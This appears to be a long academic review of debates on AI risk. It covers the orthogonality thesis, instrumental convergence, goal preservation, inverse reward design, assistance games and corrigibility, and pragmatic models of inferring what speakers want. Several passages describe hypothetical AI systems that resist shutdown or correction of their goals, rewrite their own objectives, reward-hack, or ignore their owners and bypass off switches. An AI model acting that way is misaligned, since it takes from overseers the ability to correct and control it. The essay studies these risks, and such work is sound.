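Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises, starting with general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals, so a machine that greatly exceeds humans should be able to do so too. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that the machine can't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reject all four options because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal.

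The fact that some people have given up bad goals doesn't refute the premise that a very intelligent machine could have a harmful one. Many intelligent, reflective people have kept terrible goals all their lives. To remove the risk, reflection would have to lead reliably to goals that are compatible with human survival.

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In some of the studies, they told participants to count only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, as intelligence. Participants still expected an AI that became more intelligent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The effect was about twice as large for an AI as for a human whose intelligence increased in the same way. Since people make this inference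 even when the definition gives them no reason to, how natural it feels is weak evidence that it is correct.

Müller and Cannon then try reading "intelligence" as instrumental in both premises, but game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already far exceed humans at finding means to a goal and threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to start taking that world into account. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer that does so. Told to maximise its chess performance, it works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help.

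The frame problem in AI is the problem of telling what is relevant in a given situation. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as a feature of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders and stay alive, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

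They then ask why a machine that can widen its frame this far would stop before considering whether its own goal is worth pursuing. Any such stopping point seems arbitrary to them.

But there is a non-arbitrary stopping point, because the machine is looking for whatever is relevant to its goal. Electricity affects whether it wins at chess, but whether chess is worth winning usually doesn't. The general likewise redefines her problem constantly, but always in order to win the war, and she could be brilliant at her job without ever asking whether her country should be fighting. She combines a wide frame with a fixed goal, a combination Müller and Cannon say they can't find.

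### What a superintelligent Go program could think

Müller and Cannon illustrate their challenge with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary program that is superintelligent at winning at Go. They list four thoughts that it can have under the usual argument, including that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent and that it should kill all humans if this would improve its chances. They list ten more that it supposedly can't have, for example that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

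The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He points out that a thought can be "accessible" to a program in two senses. The program may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, but being more intelligent can make it less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

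One of the ten thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else is equal. If "utility" means wins at Go, this is false, because the number of wins is one of the things being held equal. If it means the total pleasure in the world minus the suffering, the program may well agree, but it has no reason to care. Häggström's distinction also works for other thoughts on the lists:

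| Thought | Would the program accept it? | Would it affect the program's plans? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't win if someone turns it off | Yes | Yes, it would try to stay on |
| World domination may make people suffer | Yes, as a prediction | Only if the suffering affected its chances of winning |
| Stabbing the opponent hurts, so it should avoid this | It would accept that stabbing hurts, but "should" depends on its goal | Only if stabbing made it less likely to win |
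| Some things are more important than winning at Go | It would accept that they are more important to people | Only as information about people |

Davis's point about manipulation suggests that a program would need a lot of common sense about people to bribe its opponent. Instrumental intelligence can therefore include as much of this common sense as the program's plans require.

Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any reasoning that doesn't serve some goal. This is hard to test, since one can always describe a goal that a piece of reasoning might serve. But his reply doesn't depend on this claim, because it only requires every step towards the catastrophe to serve the machine's goal, as every step does in the Go example.

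### Why a machine might keep its goal

A machine that reflects on its goal needs some standard for judging it. Häggström imagines a machine that maximises paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to maximise paperclips, so it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce, and nearly always keeps its present goal. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), defends the orthogonality thesis in a similar way. Dung argues that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone and still have no motive to follow their conclusions. Dung also gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. Judged by that goal, losing the desire to win would be bad, since he might then join the other side.

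There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine agrees to change its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, its final goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not to maximise paperclips.

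*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether a machine protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it rewrite its goal so that every situation counts as perfect. Suppose the agent has ten games left and would win eight with its present goal. If it rewrote the goal, it would stop trying and win only one.

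| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it would play worse | 8 | 1 | Keeps it |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing any effect on its play | 8 | 8 | Could do either |
| By whichever goal it would have at the time | 8 | 10 | Rewrites it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of the first kind makes only changes that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. They also note that it will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in that goal. A climate system of this kind that aimed only at a carbon dioxide level would try to keep that aim even after its designers realised their mistake. The agent that judges by its future goal does abandon its original one, but this does not help Müller and Cannon, because the agent ends up with a goal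 that any outcome satisfies.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue.

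Critics reply that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. Southan answers that she can be instrumentally rational even if she sets herself up to fail at a goal, as long as she no longer has that goal when the failure happens.

The critics seem right if Marian's goal is for the wall to end up blue, because that outcome depends on what she does tomorrow. Southan may be right about an agent that cares about a goal only while it has that goal. He accepts that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, and he doesn't predict that they will abandon them. An agent that drops a bad goal also doesn't necessarily adopt a good one.

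### Whether knowing what is right would change the goal

So far, the machine has judged its goal only by that goal's own standard. Moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants or believes, suggests another standard. If it is true, a machine might discover that its goal was wrong in the way it might discover a law of physics. But it could still ignore the discovery. Häggström says that a superintelligence would be bound to reform only if three claims were all true:

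- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this moral internalism.

Most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails if, and only if, all three claims are true. The reply can therefore hold even if moral realism is true, as long as moral knowledge can fail to motivate. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is also slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like maximising paperclips, which the three claims together would rule out.

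Müller and Cannon think that people who rely on either escape route should say so and argue for it. They suggest that someone who thinks any goal is as good as any other can call human extinction a risk only from their own ethical standpoint. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. It probably would not be, but the machine in the scenario lacks *moral* motivation and may still be extremely motivated to win at Go.

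Specialists disagree about these claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual figure is probably lower.

Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't make us safe. Internalists know that some people can discuss ethics expertly and feel no pull to act on it. They say that such people don't sincerely judge that an action is wrong, and perhaps only use the word "wrong" as others do. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could say that it had never made a real moral judgement. That would describe the machine differently without changing what it does. And if moral knowledge has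 to include motivation, it's doubtful that intelligence alone would give a machine that knowledge.

Objective morality might not favour humans either. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would have a reason to convert human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. He suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure and humans keep the Milky Way.

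### Goals that a machine has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives a different reason to expect good behaviour, one that doesn't require moral realism. He starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, whether paperclips 20 nanometres long count, or whether ordinary paperclips count if there is no paper left to clip. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

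It is hard to see how a machine could learn its final goal. It would need a standard for judging whether it had the goal right, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Without a standard, any change to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen proposes coherence, which means fitting beliefs and possible versions of the goal together until they conflict as little as possible. He thinks people do this too. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, he seems to have improved his goals, not merely swapped them.

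Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to ethics:

1. It has to plan for future versions of itself, and its goal must fit with theirs.
2. Software can be copied and altered easily, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and a descendant.
3. The same applies in the other direction. The machine's designers are its predecessors, and it continues their project.
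4. Their purposes therefore help to determine what its goal is. It will see why people want paperclips, and make useful ones.
5. The designers' goals are in turn connected with other people's, so the machine will try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this more or less *is* ethical reasoning.

The first step of this argument is convincing. A machine that has to fill in the details of a vague goal needs a source for them, and the intent of the people who set the goal is an obvious one. If an AI told to "stop climate change" had to work out what that meant, it would have good reason to consider why anyone wanted it.

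The third step is much weaker, because a machine can be coherent without adopting its designers' purpose, just as an employee can be coherent without adopting her employer's aims. Petersen himself mentions the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because so many claims would all have to be true. Six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also concedes that the argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape, size and alloy.

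### Recent arguments about evolution, training and power

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a more radical position than Petersen, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. It argues that in living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms, but those needs are the organism's own. If AI systems developed in the same way, we might expect them to value their own survival, which wouldn't be reassuring.

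Dung points out that developers can train the same kind of system to pursue nearly any reward. For example, a video-game agent may become superhumanly good at collecting points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether this extends to the very broad abilities of a superintelligence, since training a system to do everything might restrict which goals it could end up with.

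Other philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis, at least for the sake of argument, and question the next step in the argument for catastrophic risk. The thesis doesn't make a harmful goal likely, so people who predict catastrophe usually add the claim of instrumental convergence. According to this claim, agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as power, resources and their own survival. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the claim requires an account of what it is for an action to promote a goal.

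Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Häggström would expect, and towards choices that leave more options open later. But he thinks these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formal argument that power is useful for most goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument about power-seeking AI.

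These papers challenge the usual argument more seriously than the charge of ambiguity does. More careful wording can avoid the ambiguity, but it can't settle whether most goals would lead a superintelligence to seek dangerous amounts of power, because that depends on how such systems would behave.

### What each sense leaves standing

The two senses of intelligence turn out to be at least four, with different consequences for the climate case:

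| What "intelligence" includes | Would the system know what people want? | Would it change its goal to fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding means within one narrow task, like a Go program | Not necessarily | No |
| Finding means anywhere in the world | Yes, where this helps with its goal | Only if the change served its present goal |
| All this, plus the ability to reflect on its goals | Yes | Possibly, depending on the standard it used |
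| All this, plus reflection that reliably leads to good goals | Yes | Yes, by definition |

In the first sense of intelligence, the premise about escaping human control is doubtful, as Müller and Cannon say. In the second or third, both premises can be true together, so the argument for some risk still holds. In the fourth, the orthogonality thesis is false. But anyone who uses the fourth sense has to show that the powerful machines people actually build will be intelligent in that sense. Definitions that include common sense faced the same problem.

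The second sense of intelligence includes understanding what people intend, because a system that deals with people needs to predict them. This is true even if the definition leaves out ethics and self-reflection. The disputed claim is that a system would also revise its goals in light of what it understood. That requires either a moral truth that motivates any sufficiently intelligent agent or a system that people have built to care about what they meant.

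Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, if people designed or used it badly, even though they wouldn't call it superintelligent.

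## Mathematical models of working out what a speaker wants

Researchers have developed mathematical models for inferring what a speaker wants but hasn't said. The models use what people usually want to calculate a probability for each thing the speaker might mean. Choosing a plan takes a further calculation, so two agents can agree exactly about what a speaker wants and still act differently.

### Cooperative speakers

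In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners can work out what a speaker has left unsaid because they assume the speaker is cooperating with them. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute whatever the conversation requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, they should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, try to say what is true, and be relevant and clear.

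The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats Grice's example of a driver who mentions being low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. The reply doesn't logically imply that the station is open. But it would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that the speaker thinks it is open. Grice called such an inference a conversational implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

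"Stop climate change" carries the same kind of implicature, that the speaker wants people to survive. The speaker doesn't say so because the listener doesn't need to be told. To cancel the implicature, the speaker would have to add something like "and I don't mind if people die".

In Grice's account of requests, a listener can also understand what a speaker wants without intending to do it. Someone who says "Close the door" intends the listener to recognise that they want it closed and, partly for that reason, to form an intention to close it.

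Grice's maxims often conflict, and some critics complain that he did not work them out in enough detail to explain many implicatures. They also don't include a measure of how confident a listener should be, which matters a great deal if the listener is about to act.

### The rational speech act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned the idea into an equation:

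P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning)

- P(meaning) is the prior, the probability that the listener gives to a meaning before hearing anything.
- P(words | meaning) is the chance that a speaker with that meaning would choose those words.
- P(meaning | words) is the posterior, the listener's probability after hearing the words.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

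Suppose a speaker can use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. In Frank and Goodman's model, speakers are twice as likely to choose a word that fits one object as a word that fits two. A speaker who means the blue circle will therefore say "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square will say "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. If the listener at first thought all the objects equally likely, hearing "blue" makes the blue square 60% likely and the circle 40%, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

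Frank and Goodman tested this by asking people to bet. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use, and a second group of 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. To measure the prior, a third group bet on the object without knowing the word. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the bets of the first group (0.98) and the second (0.99). Some predictions were easy because a word often rules an object out completely, but the correlation was still 0.87 without the predictions of 0% and 100%. The prior alone hardly correlated with the second group's bets (0.19).

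This became the Rational Speech Act framework. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, write that its predictions of human behaviour are consistently correct. However, most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, and *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes applications to natural conversation as still at an early stage. The paper also repeats a warning from Goodman and a colleague that the framework's most limiting idealisation is its assumption that speakers are cooperative. That assumption is a serious problem for modelling propaganda, but less so for instructions, because people who give instructions normally want to be understood.

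For the present question, the lack of a theory of the prior is a bigger gap. Frank and Goodman could not predict from theory which object people would find most likely, so they measured it. That is feasible with three coloured shapes, but the prior for a request about the climate has to include what people generally want, which is a large part of common sense.

### The climate instruction as a calculation

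Suppose an agent hears "Stop climate change" and considers only two kinds of speaker. The first wants people kept safe, and the second would accept any means of stopping climate change. The agent's prior is 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The first kind of speaker gives this instruction without mentioning safety with probability 0.8, since that condition seems too obvious to state. The second does so with probability 0.2, because someone with such an unusual attitude would usually mention it.

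- People kept safe: 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792
- Any means: 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002
- Posterior that the speaker wants people kept safe: 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.002) ≈ 0.9975

The agent is now almost certain what the speaker wants. It has two plans:

| Plan | Literal score for stopping climate change | Value to a speaker who wants people kept safe | Value to a speaker who accepts any means | Expected value to the speaker |
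|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | about −997 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the literal score picks the drastic plan, because 10 is more than 6. An agent that maximises expected value to the speaker picks the moderate plan, because 6 is more than −997. Both agents believe there is a 99.75% chance that the speaker wants people kept safe. Teaching the first agent more about people could raise its estimate to 100% without changing its choice.

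Most of the confidence comes from the prior. If the agent had started out thinking the two kinds of speaker equally likely, the instruction would have raised its confidence only to 0.8. But an agent that maximises value to the speaker doesn't need to be so confident. Even at 0.8, it would value the drastic plan at −798. It would choose that plan only if it was more than 99.6% sure that the speaker would accept any means. So modest common sense is enough in this case, provided the agent has the right goal and knows how bad the drastic plan would be for most speakers.

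The agents also differ in what they would gain by asking a question. If the second agent asks whether people must be kept safe, there is about a 0.25% chance that the answer will let it switch from a plan worth 6 to one worth 10. The question is therefore worth about 0.01, and the agent should ask only if the inconvenience to the speaker is less than that. Asking about something unclear, such as whether the speaker would accept new nuclear power stations, could be worth far more. For the first agent, both questions are worthless unless the answer would help it raise its score.

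The second agent isn't necessarily good. If the speaker really would accept any means and said so convincingly, the agent would carry out the drastic plan. The calculation makes it faithful to the speaker, so it protects other people only as far as the speaker cares about them.

### A written objective as evidence

A speaker may leave something out because it is obvious or because they never thought of it. Engineers often make the second kind of omission when they write objectives. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that researchers have tested some of these speaker models only on simulated listeners, which do not account for the possibility that the speaker overlooked something.

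*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same kind of reasoning to an objective written in code. The paper itself draws the parallel with Grice, treating the designer as the speaker and the written objective as what the designer says. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect lava, so her objective doesn't account for it. A robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight through the lava.

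The alternative is for the robot to work out which objectives Alice might really have had in mind, given what she wrote and where she expected the robot to operate. The model assumes that

P(written objective | wanted objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the robot would do, by the *wanted* objective, if it followed the written one in the environment that Alice was thinking of. The number β says how good Alice is at writing objectives. That environment had no lava, so objectives that penalise lava, ignore it or even reward it would all have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns that it doesn't know what Alice thinks about lava.

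This still doesn't determine where the robot should drive. Suppose a short cut through lava saves 1 point, and the robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected value takes the short cut. A robot that considers the worst case compares −9 for the short cut with 0 for going round, and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a worst-case rule because planning with the average would have ignored the uncertainty they had calculated. Here too, agents with the same beliefs about what someone wants behave differently.

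Tests of the method used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that treated the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted ran into lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when they had no lava detector and had to rely on raw sensor readings. All the methods did much worse when the objective depended on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, since it could misclassify lava as a target.

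In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but on the test maps some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could mistake these squares for the target and head for them. The other robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on, which is a simple defence against reward hacking.

The robot only needed to know what Alice had considered, not that lava is dangerous. In the climate case, engineers who wrote a carbon dioxide target were presumably thinking of wind farms and forests, so such an agent would conclude that the target is no guide to plans that remove people. It could be cautious about those plans without much common sense, but it would be just as cautious about an excellent new source of energy that nobody had imagined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as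 well as lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer follow-up questions. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work well unless the objectives the robot considers include something close to the true one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true objective separately from the written one, but its agent simply optimises the written one.

### Assistance games

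*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a model that specifies the agent's goal as well as its beliefs. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The robot doesn't know these preferences at the start and has to learn them from what the person does.

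The robot's goal is always to get the person what they want, and learning about the person makes it better at this. If someone's behaviour in the morning suggests that they want coffee, the robot should try to get them coffee, rather than start wanting coffee itself. In the climate case, the agent that maximises value to the speaker has a goal of this kind, and the literal agent doesn't.

In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach. In one example from the paper, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49, and the robot at first treats every division of value between them as equally likely.

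| What the person makes | What the robot concludes, if it assumes that the person acts as if alone | What the robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | Paperclips are worth more, 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| 1 of each | Both are worth the same | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

Someone working alone would do better to choose two paperclips. When a robot is watching, the person does better to give up 0.02 in value and signal more clearly what they want. The speakers Grice describes similarly choose their words for what a listener will infer from them.

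A robot in an assistance game has a reason to accept correction, like the Nanny that aimed at what its programmers meant. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such an agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The proof is valid, but these two conditions don't always hold, because people sometimes press the wrong button and often notice things that a machine doesn't.

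### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to assistance games is that they depend entirely on the robot's model of the person. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a game in which one programming error is enough to make the robot ignore its owner. The owner has one of two equally likely sets of preferences, and the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign where it should have a minus.

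| Action | True value, preferences A | True value, preferences B | Faulty robot's value, preferences A | Faulty robot's value, preferences B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot rates the risky action as better for the person whichever preferences they have, so nothing they say can change what it does. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the person has preferences B, which lowers the person's average score over all games by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the person expects to lose overall whatever they do.

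An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey shows that hard-coding the robot to stop when told would raise the expected result to 0.9, but only if the robot can't bypass the switch. The earlier theorems about deferring to people don't apply here because they assume the robot has correct beliefs about what people value.

A similar error would be fatal in the climate case. If the agent's code assigned the drastic plan a value of +1,000 for a speaker who wants people kept safe, the agent would believe that both kinds of speaker preferred that plan. It would be trying to serve the speaker, and could be right about which kind of speaker it had, but the speaker's protests would not change its choice.

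Carey's game doesn't show that such errors are likely. One could also object that the robot should have been less certain about its own code. Carey answers that no real system can reason about every possible error, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which can also be wrong. This seems right, and it is a good reason to want an off switch that works even when the robot's model of people is wrong.

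The model can also fail without any bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone will treat a block at the side as evidence for the first shape, but only at odds of two to one. If it started out 30% sure of the first shape, it ends up 46% sure and finishes the second. When the person wants the first shape but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second, no move by the person can stop it from finishing the second.

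A robot that interprets the person's moves as messages doesn't have this problem. In the class of tasks that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, it can identify the goal from a single move. Other researchers worried that such a robot would be more easily misled when people aren't trying to send messages. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do. Unlike in the climate calculation, the difference here is in how well the robots understand the person, since both aim to help.

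Real people are harder to model than these examples suggest. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures they had in mind. Simulated players that pursued their goal as well as possible were very poor models of humans, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes while real players finished 25%. Simulated players that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play were much more realistic.

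Real people rated the helpfulness of the assistant trained with one of these at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others. This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems, although the goal was still a fixed arrangement of blocks that a computer could check.

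*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version of these games in which the person and the assistant have to learn to communicate through repeated play. It proves that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would have achieved. This limit applies to the hardest cases, so a system may do much better in ordinary ones.

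### Language models as listeners and assistants

Language models supply a ready-made prior about what people want, which the earlier work lacked. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested how well they use it in a party game where a player guesses a number on a scale between two opposites from a short clue, such as "early winter" for 70 on a scale from hot to cold. When simply asked to guess, the best models were about as accurate as people. Adding an explicit Rational Speech Act calculation did not significantly improve their guesses, but it did improve the clues they gave.

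Perhaps the models had already learned to make the inference. But people's guesses varied more than the models', and the paper suggests the models may be overconfident listeners. Overconfidence matters more for an agent than for a player, because an agent that is too sure what someone means will ask too few questions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) notes that the wider evidence is also mixed, with some studies finding that language models pick up on implied meanings without special training and others finding large gaps.

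Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a reliable system needs an explicit, stable model of what it and its user both take for granted, and that language models have none. Frank and Goodman's equation requires this shared knowledge but doesn't specify how a system must store it. The party game results suggest that a model can often use such knowledge without a separate store. They don't resolve Worden's concern about reliability, because a model that does well on average can still occasionally misread a speaker terribly.

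Standard assistance games assume that the person has fixed preferences from a known list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, point out that this doesn't hold in conversation, where someone may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that it can't contain dairy. Their system uses a language model to propose possible goals in plain English, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest as the conversation goes on. They don't claim that it finds the best solution, so the theorems about ideal assistants don't automatically apply to it.

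Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use language models to make the kind of calculation about questions that appeared in the climate example. Their system does the following:

1. It lists several things that the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It imagines how a user with each of these wishes would answer a question.
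3. It estimates how much better its action would be after hearing the answer.
4. It asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

In a simulated kitchen, users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. When the system had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, the system often did better by acting first. Acting first is sensible when answering an ambiguous question, but a correction would come too late for a drastic plan.

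Ordinary language models did not make this trade-off well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer, the models generally asked fewer clarifying questions and seemed to use the extra effort to polish their answers. So more reasoning doesn't automatically make a system check what its user meant. However, the users in these experiments were also language models, and real users may be less consistent.

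The same mathematics can help to separate a language model's knowledge from the weight it gives to different goals. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked models what someone would say about a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. They used a Rational Speech Act model of politeness, in which the speaker balances giving information, sparing the friend's feelings and making a good impression. Two speakers with the same low opinion of the cake can therefore choose different words, such as "terrible" or "not amazing", because they weigh these goals differently.

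When Murthy and colleagues told models to be informative or to be kind, the estimated weights shifted in the expected direction, and by more than they do in people given the same goals. In a separate set of open models trained on people's preferences, the largest shifts came in the first quarter of that training. These weights summarise choices among eight phrases, so they are weak evidence of what a model would pursue if it could act freely. But they show that researchers can measure a system's priorities separately from its knowledge.

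A mathematical description can also fit a system without showing what the system is trying to do. *CRAFT* (2026) reports a proof that one can view any language model as a speaker that considers how a listener will understand it. For a model trained on human feedback, the listener in this description is a learned reward function, a proxy for what people want. An assistance game, by contrast, rewards the agent according to the person's real preferences. Theorems about these games describe how an agent would behave if it had an accurate model of people and aimed to satisfy those preferences. Only experiments on a language model can show whether training has given it that aim.

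## Studies of common sense and measured intelligence in people

People have both general intelligence and common sense, so arguments about whether the two must go together often rely on evidence about people. Mitchell, for example, doubts that a machine could surpass us at everything and still be mechanical, because human intelligence doesn't work that way. Psychologists have studied how much common sense infants have before anyone could have taught them, and whether adults who score higher on intelligence tests have more common sense.

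### What infants expect

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long infants look at an event. An infant who sees the same event many times loses interest, then looks longer at something that seems new or surprising.

In 1992 Elizabeth Spelke, whose work underlies much of the Core Knowledge theory that Chollet uses, published experiments of this kind with three colleagues. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters put a shelf in the ball's path. The infants looked longer when the ball turned up on the floor, as if it had passed through the shelf, than when it rested on the shelf. They had already seen the ball on the floor many times, so novelty alone doesn't explain this. But infants of the same age showed no surprise at a ball that had stopped in mid-air.

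In 1998, Amanda Woodward studied infants' expectations about people. Nine-month-olds watched an arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the same place for a different toy than when it went to a new place for the same toy. So they seem to have noticed what the person wanted, not just where the arm moved. They didn't react this way when a rod touched the toy instead of a hand. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern.

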